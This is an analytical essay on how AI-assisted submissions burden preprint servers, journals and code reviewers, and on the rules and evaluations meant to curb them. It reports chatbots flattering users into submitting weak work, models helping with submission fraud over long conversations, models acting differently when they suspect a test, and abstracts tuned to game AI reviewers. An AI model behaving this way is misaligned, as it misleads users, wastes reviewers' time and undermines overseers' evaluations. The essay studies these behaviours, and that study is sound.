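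arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that there are plenty of possible tools for screening submissions, but that testing and installing them takes a lot of work and they soon go out of date as AI models change and users adapt.

Small preprint servers have less to spend. engrXiv depends on $500 annual contributions from libraries and other organisations. When an AI slop paper gets past its moderators, engrXiv also pays to host it and register a DOI, the permanent identifier used to cite it.

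A publisher that charges authors can pass such costs on to them. MDPI, a large open-access publisher, received 12% more manuscripts in 2025 and invested in 1,700 new staff, according to a company announcement carried by ALPSP (2026), a publishers' association. MDPI does not attribute the growth to AI in the announcement. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) notes that a few commercial publishers sustain operating margins above 30% because academics write and review papers for free. Those publishers could pay for more of the screening, but arXiv and engrXiv have no such profits.

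### Careful authors and newcomers

Researchers who submit good papers have to wait longer. arXiv's Thomas Dietterich told Gault that the few authors who send many weak papers can delay other people's work "for days or weeks". SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (2026) lets moderators set a doubtful paper aside and move on to papers that look more human-written. This shortens the wait for most careful authors but lengthens it for those whose prose happens to look machine-made.

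Submitting papers has become harder for newcomers. Since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. People outside universities never had that option, and they are also the least likely to know someone who can endorse them. In a self-published *Open Letter* (2026), one independent researcher complained that the system puts such people at a disadvantage. The researcher says arXiv answered a request for disability accommodation with "we cannot make exceptions". engrXiv may ask unaffiliated authors for further proof of identity, though it says it is reluctant to do so.

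Newcomers to software projects also get less help. Of the 195 reviewers who gave Rahman and colleagues a substantive answer about communication, 54 described becoming blunter or teaching less when code seemed AI-written. One said that reviews of human work require empathy, while reviews of AI work are "purely transactional". A beginner who used AI but understood the code could easily get a transactional review. Rejection can also drive people away. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Steinmacher and colleagues in which about 30% of contributors whose pull requests had failed said the experience had put them off.

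Stricter checking could widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) wants journals to rerun computations and record how AI contributed to each paper. But he warns that under-resourced institutions and the Global South would pay a disproportionate share of the cost, and proposes pooling the work and waiving fees for them.

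### Readers and flattered users

Readers lose time on the weak papers that moderators miss. If 100 of the 1,000 weak papers in the illustration got through, and 50 people spent three minutes on each before giving up, readers would lose 250 hours, 50% more than the moderators spent. No institution seems to have measured this lost time. Lovén adds that each visibly unreliable paper makes readers trust a journal's other papers less, which hurts researchers whose work is sound even if nobody delays or rejects it.

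Flattered users can lose more time than anyone who reads their work. Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours on his imaginary mathematics, while most of the experts he wrote to never replied. Even if 100 of them had each spent ten minutes on his message, they would have lost a total of about 17 hours. Others spend months on an experiment before a moderator rejects it, and an author who leaves obvious AI errors in a paper risks a year's suspension from arXiv.

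These losses fall on the person using the product, so they are not an externality. An AI company has some commercial reason to prevent them, since a user who finds out may cancel a subscription. It has much less reason to consider a moderator who has never been its customer.

### The cost of a wrong rejection

An institution can save time by rejecting everything that looks AI-written, but it will also reject some good work. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider reported that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. A journal that refused all AI-assisted work would have had to reject the proof.

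That proof also came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, so a computer could verify each step. Experts still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that takes much less time than checking a long proof by hand. A blanket ban would therefore exclude some of the work that is easiest to verify.

Whether a group of papers is worth reading depends on how many good ones it contains. If reading a paper costs *r*, a good paper is worth *V* to the field, and a share *q* of the group is good, reading the group pays off when

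$$q\,V > r$$

Suppose finding a good paper is worth $5,000, an invented figure. A ten-minute look costs about $11.50 at the US reviewers' wage, so it pays off if more than 0.23% of the papers are good. Three full reviews at $179 each cost $537, so they pay off only if more than 10.7% are good. *Organization Science* invited revisions of about 3% of its most heavily AI-written submissions. If that is a fair guide to merit, such papers deserve a quick look, but most do not deserve full review. Even if the quick look missed half of the good papers, it would pay off if more than 0.46% of the papers were good.

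*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* takes the same approach. It estimates that conference reviewing now takes six expert hours per submission, assuming three reviews of two hours each. Its proposed design would take 3.4 hours, because only the finalists get full reviews.

The harm from a wrong rejection depends on who the author is. A company with a famous theorem can post the proof on its own website and experts will read it. An unknown author may give up, or may try another journal, which delays the result and gives a second set of editors the paper to read. At arXiv, rejected papers count toward the limit of two submissions a month, as Avasthi points out, so one wrong rejection uses up half of an author's allowance. She also objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to how much time moderators have.

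### Whether the benefits show up in acceptance data

AI assistance can help people who previously could not get an expert to read their drafts. It can correct a non-native writer's English, explain a field's conventions to someone outside a university, or help a beginner fix a bug. Chakravorti and colleagues cite a body of work describing AI as a way to make access to academia fairer. arXiv accepts faithful machine translations of papers, recognising that not all researchers have access to professional translators, Slator reports. SocArXiv allows translation, copy-editing and dictation software if authors disclose using it.

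If these tools help outsiders produce acceptable work, institutions should be accepting more of it. Software projects provide the most direct test. In the projects that Afroz and colleagues studied, one-time contributors' merge rate in 2025 was 18.18% below the projection, but these people also sent 5.84% more pull requests than projected. Multiplying the two gives

$$1.0584 \times 0.8182 \approx 0.87$$

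So projects merged roughly 13% fewer pull requests from these contributors than expected. More people tried, and fewer succeeded.

This counts against the idea that AI was opening software projects to outsiders in 2025, but it isn't conclusive. Maintainers may have become more suspicious of strangers, and the tools have improved since. The category also excludes the clearest successes, because a newcomer who makes a second contribution with AI's help counts as a recurring contributor.

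There appears to be no comparable test for non-native writers. The records from *Organization Science* show that teams outside English-speaking countries use more AI and face more desk rejections, but not whether their chances have improved. A proper test would compare acceptance for those teams and for native English speakers before and after AI tools arrived. It would need the number of accepted papers as well as the acceptance rate, since a group can have more papers accepted while its rate falls. At a journal with a fixed number of places, any gain for these teams would mean fewer acceptances for other authors, though that might be fairer if those authors' main advantage had been fluent English.

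Other records are more encouraging. engrXiv and SocArXiv both posted more papers in 2025, and self-represented litigants in US federal courts reached more settlements. However, these totals do not show which authors or litigants AI helped, or whether they would have succeeded without it.

### The dispute over responsibility

arXiv holds authors responsible. Its position, as quoted in Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026), is that they have "full responsibility" for work published in their names, and it typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible. The argument is strong for careless authors, who could have checked their references, and stronger still for dishonest ones. It is weaker for flattered authors. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, selected true facts misled even a user who reasoned perfectly, so telling authors to think harder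 may not be enough. They can still be expected to seek an independent opinion before taking up a stranger's time.

Others blame institutions. All 14 organisers interviewed by Chakravorti and colleagues said peer review was under strain long before generative AI, because a small pool of unpaid reviewers handled a growing number of papers. They saw AI as amplifying that strain. Universities that promote people for publishing more have added to the load for decades. But the institutions that reward volume are mostly not the ones that screen it. arXiv's moderators don't decide who gets tenure, and Godot's maintainers don't decide which programmers get hired, so blaming "institutions" in general can put responsibility on the people who had the least influence over the volume of submissions.

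The case against AI companies is based on what their products tell users. When Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, it advised him to register with an institutional email address because arXiv treated affiliation as a sign of credibility. A company can change such advice for millions of users at once, while moderators can only deal with the resulting papers one by one. In the companies' defense, users make the final decision to submit, and the same products help people write papers that deserve acceptance. Companies are also responsible for flattery only when the praise caused the submission.

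GitHub hosts open-source projects, sells an AI assistant that writes code for them, and supplies tools for filtering submissions. Its *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) recommends that maintainers use AI to sort issues and detect duplicates. That could save them time, but it leaves volunteers to set up and supervise tools to handle a flood of submissions that GitHub's own products help create.

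Singh argues that screening institutions can influence the chatbots by publishing clearer rules. Models learn from public guidance, so they might start sending first-time authors to places that offer more feedback. SocArXiv's moderators also expect their rules to end up in training data, but they fear that models will use them to produce papers that comply with the letter of the policy.

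## Limits, fees, bans and other rules for authors

Many of the new rules at journals, conferences and preprint servers date from the second half of 2026, so few have results yet. Some limit how much each author may submit, as the NIH does with grant applications. Others charge authors, punish carelessness, or require evidence that authors understand their own paper. Hardly any directly address an author's inflated opinion of the work.

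### Quotas

A submission quota limits how many items one person may submit in a given period. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter two new papers per calendar month and no more than three active submissions at a time. Moderators used to restrain prolific authors at their own discretion. Boboris explains that before AI, people could write only so fast, so moderators just had to deal with those who submitted far more than usual. arXiv calls the quota a stopgap while it improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

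Times Higher Education reported a record 42,152 papers in October, which was 4.4% above September's total. Submissions had grown by an average of about 3.7% a month over the previous year, so the quota had no visible effect on the total in its first month. The total might have been higher without the quota, and one month is very little evidence.

Even a quota that nobody evades may remove few papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 people send one paper in a month, 3,000 send two, and 400 send ten. A limit of two per person would cut the total by 8%, from 40,000 to 36,800, and growth at last year's pace would make up the difference in about ten weeks. The cut would still help moderators if the removed papers were the worst ones, which is likely if Dietterich is right that a few authors send many weak papers.

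Those authors can also get round the limit, because arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it. The astronomy blog telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Avasthi points out that arXiv's guidance advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that a paper mill can rotate submitters in the same way. In the example, each of the 400 would need four helpers with unused slots.

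Avasthi thinks the limit will mostly affect people with honest reasons for submitting several papers at once, such as a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. A rejected paper uses up a slot, but a paper withdrawn before arXiv announces it does not, so she fears that authors will censor themselves rather than risk a rejection. arXiv presumably wants some of that caution, but authors who already doubt their work are the most likely to hold back.

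At most other venues, a paper counts toward every author's limit. Lawford gives the limits at two of them, the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) and *The Accounting Review*. The *American Journal of Political Science* announced its limit on 4 November (AJPS 2026). STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has set a limit for 2027, as has CVPR, a large computer-vision conference (*2027 Author Guidelines*).

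| Venue | Most papers per author | Period |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2, counting only the submitter | Calendar month |
| AJPS | 3, or 4 with a waiver | Any 12 months |
| JPART, from January 2027 | 3, with no more than 2 desk rejections | Calendar year |
| The Accounting Review | 8 first-round submissions | Any 24 months |
| STOC | 5 | 2027 conference |
| CVPR | 25 | 2027 conference |

JPART's rule is unusual because it depends partly on how an author's earlier papers fared. Two desk rejections use up an author's allowance even if a third submission would otherwise remain, so a hopeless paper limits its author more than a respectable one does.

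By its mid-year counts, AJPS received 19% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025, and one scholar sent it six manuscripts in four months. Its editors argue that the limit will keep out very little good work, because they know of nobody in recent years who published more than three articles there within twelve months. But the limit could still keep out good work if authors misjudge which of their papers are best. Someone who sent six papers and had one accepted would have published only one, and the limit could have blocked that paper if the author had ranked it fourth.

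AJPS expected an objection from large laboratories, whose director may be a co-author on every paper. The editors reply that even a major lab is unlikely to produce more than three papers a year that suit the journal, and they allow each person to request one extra submission a year. They hope the limit will push authors toward "realistic assessments" of their manuscripts. But a junior researcher loses the chance to submit a joint paper if a senior co-author has already used their allowance. Lawford warns that charging every co-author in full may discourage collaboration.

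The online journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) tried to avoid this by adopting a "harmonic" quota, a type of rule designed for co-authored papers, in July 2026. Its submissions had tripled in a year, and many people had sent four to six papers within a week or two.

Limiting how many papers each author may submit does not cap the total, because more authors can submit. STOC reports that after ICLR announced author limits for 2027, ICLR received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 the year before. The limits did not prevent submissions from tripling, though nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

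### Why a quota tolerates overconfidence better than a fee

Lawford asks what a quota achieves besides reducing volume. In the model, an author has more drafts than slots and knows how the drafts rank. Each draft's quality is a random number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. If the author has *M* drafts and submits the best *K*, their average quality is

$$1-\frac{K+1}{2(M+1)}$$

An author with ten drafts and two slots submits a pair that averages about 0.86. Without the quota, the author might send all ten, which average 0.5. With 20 drafts and the same quota, the pair would average 0.93. Easier drafting can therefore improve what a journal receives under a quota, because the author has more to choose from. A few extra weak drafts do no harm because the author leaves them out.

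The author only has to rank the drafts correctly, and doesn't need to know how good any of them is. Lawford makes this point about overconfidence in general and does not discuss flattery, but it seems to apply there too. If an assistant's praise raises an author's opinion of every draft by 0.3, the same two drafts still rank highest.

The effect of a fee depends on how highly the author rates each draft. Suppose the fee is high enough that a draft is worth submitting only if the author rates it above 0.8. An author who judges accurately then sends two of ten drafts on average, with an average quality of 0.9. That quality is slightly higher than under the quota, because someone with three excellent drafts can send all three and someone with none can send nothing. But an author who overrates every draft by 0.3 will send everything above 0.5, which is five drafts on average, with an average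 quality of 0.75.

The journal could raise the fee, but unflattered authors would pay it too. Suppose half of all authors overrate every draft by 0.3. To bring the average back to two papers per author, the fee has to be high enough that authors submit only drafts they rate above 0.95. The flattered authors then send 3.5 drafts each and the others send 0.5, so the flattered half supplies seven of every eight papers. The average quality of submissions falls to 0.84, slightly below what the quota achieves.

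Lawford's general result compares a quota with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. Write *s* for the share of drafts that the quota lets through, which is *K* divided by *M*. The quota does at least as well as the fee when

$$V + 2C \;\ge\; \frac{s(1-s)}{M+1}$$

Here *V* is the variance between authors in the threshold for submitting, relative to each author's usual quality. *C* is the covariance between that threshold and the author's usual quality, so it is positive if authors with stronger work have higher thresholds. In the example, *C* is zero, the left side is 0.0225 and the right side is about 0.0145. Flattery that reaches only some authors increases the variation on the left. If an assistant inflated everyone's opinion by the same amount, the journal could simply charge more.

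Differences in wealth have the same effect as uneven flattery. Lawford calculates that, with ten drafts, two slots and authors of equal average quality, a fee loses its advantage once the standard deviation of its burden on authors reaches about 15% of the average burden. A fee can also exclude some authors altogether. Suppose everyone has 20 drafts and the fee weighs 25% more heavily on half the authors than on the other half. A fee high enough to hold submissions to two per author would then stop the more burdened half from submitting anything. This result assumes that a paper's quality has an upper limit. Without one, those authors would submit rarely instead of never.

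*California Management Review* introduced a submission fee on 1 September 2026, citing a sharp increase in manuscripts and saying its existing caps had not been enough. Lawford thinks a fee and a quota might work well together, since the quota stops one person from sending huge numbers of papers and the fee discourages some of the rest. The obvious objection is that some authors have no grant or university to pay the fee. The lead developer of curl decided against charging for security reports partly because a fee would deter people with real findings.

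The quota improves quality less, or not at all, if praise distorts the ranking. Assistants probably do not praise every draft equally. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, feedback was warmer almost every time the user claimed to like the piece, so an assistant may well favour the author's favourite draft. If that draft is no better than average and praise moves it to first place, the author submits it with the best of the other nine. The pair then averages 0.70 instead of 0.86. If the ranking is random, the quota still limits volume but does not improve quality.

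There is some evidence that researchers rank their own work well. Lawford cites a study by Su and colleagues in which authors with several papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, ranked their own papers, and the rankings predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. But a newcomer with a single theory has nothing to rank and is not constrained by a limit of two papers a month. Quotas are therefore better at limiting submissions from prolific authors than from the amateurs who feature in most accounts of flattery.

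### Supplying a reviewer

Some conferences now expect authors to contribute to the reviewing that their papers require. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) applies to several computational linguistics conferences and took effect with the October 2026 round. For each submission, authors must name a qualified person to review other papers or help oversee the reviewing. That person may support at most two submissions, which can mean writing up to ten reviews. Submissions without such a person enter a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity. If a submission isn't selected, the organisers may reject it unread. Each author is also limited to 20 papers per round, with at most five as first author.

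The reviewer doesn't have to be an author, but must vouch that the paper is ready for consideration at a top conference. This comes closer than a quota to dealing with flattery, because a second person has to judge the paper's quality and be named as vouching for it. The reviewer will also have to do about five reviews in return, which is a good reason to read the paper first. The check is weaker when the reviewer is a co-author, who may have read the same compliments from the same assistant.

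The organisers received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. They give 38% as the share from authors with no publication record they could find, but also as the share that supplied no reviewer, so it is unclear which they counted. Newcomers asked for one free submission each. The organisers refused because most people who sent unsupported papers had sent only one, and had still overloaded the reviewers. Even a limit of one paper per person would have left most of the problem unsolved at this venue.

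The lottery is hard on newcomers with good papers because papers are drawn regardless of quality. To help them, the organisers have accepted more kinds of experience as a qualification for reviewing and plan to match newcomers with mentors. If more people volunteer to review, more of the unsupported papers will get a review.

Under CVPR's blunter version, an author may join only one paper on which nobody has had a paper accepted at a venue CVPR lists, but up to 25 with experienced co-authors. This rule targets the right group if CVPR's surge resembles the one Ginsparg described at arXiv, which came mainly from new submitters. If the surge came from a few prolific authors, as Dietterich suggests for arXiv, a limit of 25 is far too high to affect most of them.

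### Bans, pauses and disclosure

arXiv restricted two kinds of paper before it limited numbers. Since late October 2025, authors in computer science have needed to show that a review article (a summary of existing research) or a position paper (an argued opinion) has passed peer review elsewhere. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to 404 Media, and called many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies". It presented the change as stricter enforcement, because its rules had never guaranteed a place for such papers and moderators had accepted them at their discretion.

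The rule saves time because a moderator can recognise a review article without judging its quality. But it also stops people who write useful surveys from sharing them before peer review, which is the main purpose of a preprint server. Avasthi called this building a journal by accident.

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Moderators need what arXiv calls incontrovertible evidence, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a chatbot's leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich wrote that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper", 404 Media reported. He also said that after the ban, a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept an author's later papers before arXiv would take them. Two months later, Steinn Sigurðsson described a milder version to CERN Courier, saying that arXiv requires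 this peer-reviewed acceptance in some cases and typically lifts the requirement after three such papers.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports the main doubts about arXiv's ban. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cites an estimate that authors will post thousands of manuscripts with made-up references on arXiv every year. arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals, which would add to the workload that the ban is supposed to reduce. If they pursued only a few cases, a careless author would have little to fear. For example, if arXiv banned one offender in fifty, the average penalty would be about a week's suspension.

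Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supports the ban because research has few ways of enforcing its many rules. She thinks it mainly threatens paper mills, and notes that legitimate authors can appeal. Some academics consider a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence. The ban can also affect people who did not write the offending passage, since arXiv typically holds every consenting co-author responsible. arXiv makes an exception for teams of thousands, relying on the collaboration to identify and punish the member at fault.

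arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. Neither method would catch a flattered author who had checked every reference. The ban gives that author a reason to tidy the bibliography but no reason to doubt the theory.

SocArXiv's three-month pause on papers about AI was a stopgap too. Moderators could reject such papers because of their topic, except for some empirical studies of AI in society. This meant they spent less time on each paper, but it also shut out sound research on an important subject. The pause was meant to encourage those authors to publish elsewhere, so some of the screening work may have moved to other moderators.

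Under the policy that followed, Cohen writes, the moderators insist on human judgement and will neither defer to automated systems nor enter an arms race with the people who run the machines. They refer people who submit AI-written work to aiXiv, a server that accepts it. They also hope to guide independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards. Human judgement is hard for authors to predict, and Cohen acknowledges that the policy will not be algorithmically pure. SocArXiv handles disagreements through appeals, which take more of the moderators' time.

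A conference on the social effects of computing has moved in the opposite direction and loosened its rules. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2026 conference prohibited AI-generated text and allowed only disclosed help with matters such as grammar. For 2027, authors may use AI to create content if they disclose substantive uses and accept full responsibility. This removes an obstacle for honest authors who rely on AI, but the rule still depends on honesty, and the EA Forum found such disclosures unreliable. Reviewers also can't tell from a disclosure that AI wrote a passage whether AI praised the idea.

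### Having authors explain their papers

Other rules test whether authors understand what they have submitted. In September 2026 TMLR described an informal trial in which one of its editors picked ten papers that were about to be desk-rejected and asked their authors to talk about them. Most could not explain the basics or the technical details of their papers. Because the editor chose papers that were already failing, the result does not show how common the problem is among all submissions, or how authors with good papers would have done.

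TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) introduces automated interviews from January 2027. Some authors will have to answer questions from a system called greCAPTCHA before their papers receive full review. Its designers drew on research into educational testing and evaluated the questions in an experiment with people. Automation keeps editors' workload low but shifts the work to authors, and some competent researchers may do badly because they are nervous or working in a second language.

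An interview should catch careless authors and people who submit a machine's work without reading it, but it is less certain to catch an author whom an AI has flattered. Allan Brooks, for example, could probably have talked about his theory at length. Questions about ordinary mathematics might have exposed the problem even if questions about his paper did not. An interviewer could also ask authors to estimate their chance of acceptance, which would help measure how well calibrated they are.

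TMLR will also require each author to write a sentence or two on how the paper fits into their wider research, and will publish these statements. It will expect more ambitious work too. If a few generic prompts to an AI agent could produce a piece of research, the editors will treat it as a class project, which has never been enough for acceptance. Some papers that TMLR would once have accepted will now count as low-merit submissions, so its rejection rate may rise next year even if authors send the same work.

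STOC's organisers worry about authors who submit AI solutions to problems they don't understand. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the past two years and expects 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. Submissions to two other theory conferences have already risen by 50% and 66%. People in the field know how high STOC's standard is and hold back weaker papers, which has always helped the conference. The organisers do not expect the same restraint from outsiders who are unfamiliar with that standard, and praise from an AI assistant could only make it less likely.

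STOC will limit each author to five papers, show reviewers the authors' names, publish every submission, and require a video. The organisers hope authors will be less willing to put their names on an unfinished draft that anyone can read. Publicity may deter authors who suspect their paper is weak, but authors flattered by AI would probably welcome it.

Publishing the submissions also allows reviewers to use AI models without breaching confidentiality. Because the submissions name their authors, this creates a risk for people outside well-known universities. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection less often when it was given an author's name and university. STOC describes all its new rules as experiments and plans to keep the ones that work.

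### Checking papers by machine

The rules so far are mostly meant to reduce the number of papers people have to read. If checking took less work, an institution could handle more papers, and authors could use some of the same checks before they submit.

ICLR gave authors a week of free access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool in September 2026. The tool privately points out problems that a reviewer might raise, and the conference does not use its comments to decide on papers. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from earlier trials. At STOC, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental results ran new experiments because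 of it.

Candid criticism from an AI is the opposite of flattery, and it excludes nobody. The surveys show that some authors will act on it, but they come from Google and the conferences, cover only people who chose to respond, and concern revisions to papers. Reviewers' workload depends more on how many authors read the criticism and decided not to submit. Better feedback could even increase that workload if it helped hesitant authors repair their papers and submit them, though editors would presumably welcome those papers.

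Conferences and journals are also adding AI to the review itself. Since July 2026, TMLR has obtained one AI review of every submission in addition to the usual human reviews. The AI review covers only whether the work is sound. According to its *Call for Papers*, AISTATS 2027, a conference on AI and statistics, will send authors an AI review together with the others. People still read the paper in both cases, so the AI review adds information but may not save much time.

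AI triage saves more time because it removes papers before people review them in full. CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction, has introduced "Assisted Desk Rejects" for 2027. Echtler (2026), a researcher in the field, asked the organisers to name the model and publish the instructions they give it. The request is reasonable, since authors can hardly challenge a rejection based on a standard they cannot see.

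However, publishing the instructions would make the system easier to manipulate. Researchers reported in June 2026 that abstracts can be tuned to please AI reviewers for about $1 each. With the conference's own prompt and model, an author could test each version before submitting. Even at $1 each, a paper mill could tune a thousand abstracts for less than two days' pay at the US reviewers' wage. Honest authors who keep revising until an AI assistant approves may do something similar by accident, because they are also selecting wording that AI models like. In *LLM-REVAL*, rewording alone raised papers' scores by about a quarter of a point.

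Triage based on an AI's general impression therefore has the same weakness as an author's chat with a flattering assistant, because both reward text that seems good to a model. A check with a definite answer is harder to manipulate. Avasthi wants arXiv to favour papers that link their claims to raw data, code and version histories, and to have machines test whether the statistics follow from the data. Honest researchers already produce most of this material, but faking it convincingly for many empty papers would take much more work. The burden would be greater in fields that do not produce such records, and for researchers who cannot make their data public.

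The most reliable check of this kind is in mathematics, where a computer can verify formal proofs such as the Lean proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. A false proof will fail this check however polished or praised it is. An amateur whose assistant calls a proof revolutionary could learn that it fails before a moderator sees it. Requiring formal proofs from everyone would exclude mathematicians who don't know Lean, though AI models can now do much of the translation into Lean.

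A verified proof can still make a poor paper. The theorem may be trivial, or the formal statement may not mean what the author thinks it means. *Certification under Cheap Generation* describes how valid but insignificant papers clog the queue, and someone at the journal still has to decide whether a trivial result is worth publishing.

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Ma's "blueprints" are meant to help there by setting out, in a structured form, how a paper's claims depend on its evidence. A reviewer could then go straight to the claim the others rest on. But a blueprint would not show that the evidence is real, and a chatbot could produce a tidy one for an empty paper as easily as it writes an abstract. A journal would also have to check the underlying data and code, and authors without help from a librarian or a software engineer would probably find those checks the hardest to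 satisfy.

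## Whether AI labs should measure and reduce the effect

A journal or a court can act only once a submission arrives. By then the author may have spent weeks talking to an assistant, and the company that runs the assistant usually has the only other record of those conversations. AI labs already test for flattery before releasing a model. A few tests also measure whether models help people produce or submit bad research.

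### The AFIM benchmark

The closest precedent for measuring the burden on institutions is AFIM, a test of 13 models that Alexander Alemi and Paul Ginsparg posted on Alemi's website in January 2026. It measures how readily models help people get papers onto arXiv, in five classes of request from naive curiosity to deliberate fraud. Alemi, who works at Anthropic, took part in a personal capacity, but the company's coding agent, Claude Code, largely designed and ran the test. An AI judge rated how far each model went along with the requests.

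The length of the conversation made a large difference. When the simulated user asked only once, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request. In longer exchanges, it and all the other models either complied or gave information that the user could act on. Scientific American reports that versions of Claude resisted repeated requests best, and that versions of Grok and early versions of GPT did worst. People who develop a theory with a chatbot rarely stop after one message, so a lab that tested only single requests would miss much of this behavior.

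Claude's lead would be more convincing if another company's model had designed the test, because what Claude Code treats as a good reply probably resembles what Anthropic trains its models to give. Repeating the test with requests written by arXiv's moderators would settle the matter.

Only the naive class has much to do with flattery, since fraudsters know their papers are bad. Even in that class, AFIM measures how much a model helps, not how much it praises. According to Alemi's website, models should ideally direct non-scientists with pet theories away from arXiv. By that standard, a model would do well if it called such a theory brilliant and recommended a hobbyists' forum, but might do badly if it explained why the theory fails and then answered a question about how arXiv works.

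### What Anthropic tests before a release

Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), a document on its abilities and safety, Anthropic did so because its staff had noticed more spurious papers reaching journals and conferences. They blamed AI partly for helping unscrupulous researchers, and partly for enabling "novices who falsely believe that they have made important discoveries". They also wrote that the volume slows peer review and can drown out junior and non-professional researchers who have genuine findings, so at least one lab has acknowledged that the effect harms people outside the conversation.

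In the test, an AI played users at five levels, from a curious non-scientist to someone planning academic fraud. It pressed for help over several turns, under instructions not to contribute new ideas or do any of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each reply on a scale from explicit refusal to full facilitation. Opus 4.6 started generating content that could be used for fraud in response to one of 90 prompts, about 1%. Scientific American puts Grok-3's rate at more than 30%. These rates can't be compared with AFIM's, because Anthropic counted only generated content and AFIM also counted useful advice.

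One failure in 90 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. If Anthropic divided the prompts evenly, each level had only 18, and a model that passed all 18 could still fail about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about honest novices in particular. An assistant could also pass if it wrote nothing for a novice but told them that their idea deserves a wider audience.

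Two later Anthropic system cards list no junk-science test in their contents. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, came out in September. Both report a broad automated audit. In the September audit, AI investigators ran about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions, and an AI judge scored the model on several dozen traits. Some scenarios may resemble the junk-science test, but the test has no separate score.

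The audit defines flattery as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition" and groups it with encouraging delusions as a way of misleading users. Other scores cover harm to outsiders from cooperating with fraud, helping to build weapons, and contacting third parties without the user's approval. None of them covers the case where a model tells a user that a paper is excellent and the user then decides to submit it.

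By these measures, Anthropic's models are improving. The September model was less flattering overall than earlier ones. When users insisted on something that Opus 5 knew to be wrong, it gave in less often than most recent Claude models, though more often than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview. But Anthropic warns that the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models and hard to interpret on their own. Nobody can calculate from a lower flattery score how many fewer papers arXiv received.

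The audit also has gaps where flattery does the most damage. Anthropic lists non-English conversations among the audit's blind spots, along with very long conversations like the one that misled Allan Brooks.

Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. These transcripts cover every kind of behaviour, not just flattery, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this suspicion changes what the model does. If suspecting a test makes a model franker, the audit understates how much the model flatters real users.

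A model can also overrate a paper for reasons other than flattery. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, quotes Anthropic's finding in the November card that Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". When expert teams used the model on scientific problems, it tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. This error would give an author with a trivial result the same undeserved encouragement as flattery, and training the model to be less agreeable might not correct it.

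Academic measures of flattery also mostly concern the conversation. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues had 877 people read conversations between users and chatbots and rate the chatbot. The resulting scale has eight questions covering three traits: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. AI raters using the same questions could also tell flattering chatbots from challenging ones, so a lab could apply the scale to large numbers of conversations. But the scale is meant for topics with no right answer, and it measures whether the chatbot supported the user's view, not whether the view deserved support. A chatbot that correctly approved a sound proof would score higher for uncritical agreement than one that wrongly disputed it.

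### Arguments for and against measuring

Researchers can test how an assistant responds, and institutions can count the submissions they receive, but only a lab can connect the two. It can see that a user asked whether their work was good, received praise and then asked how to submit it. It can also change the assistant and see what happens next. OpenAI's user trial of its April 2025 update covered only the people talking to the model, which illustrates the risk of not measuring effects on anyone else.

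A lab can measure how flattery affects what its users submit by giving a random half of them a franker assistant. The two halves will have the same career incentives and drafting tools on average, so any difference in what they submit must come from the assistant's frankness or from chance. This works even though nobody can say why a particular paper was submitted, since the same author may have had an easy draft, a promotion to win and a flattering assistant. Drug trials also measure a drug's effect without establishing why any one patient recovered.

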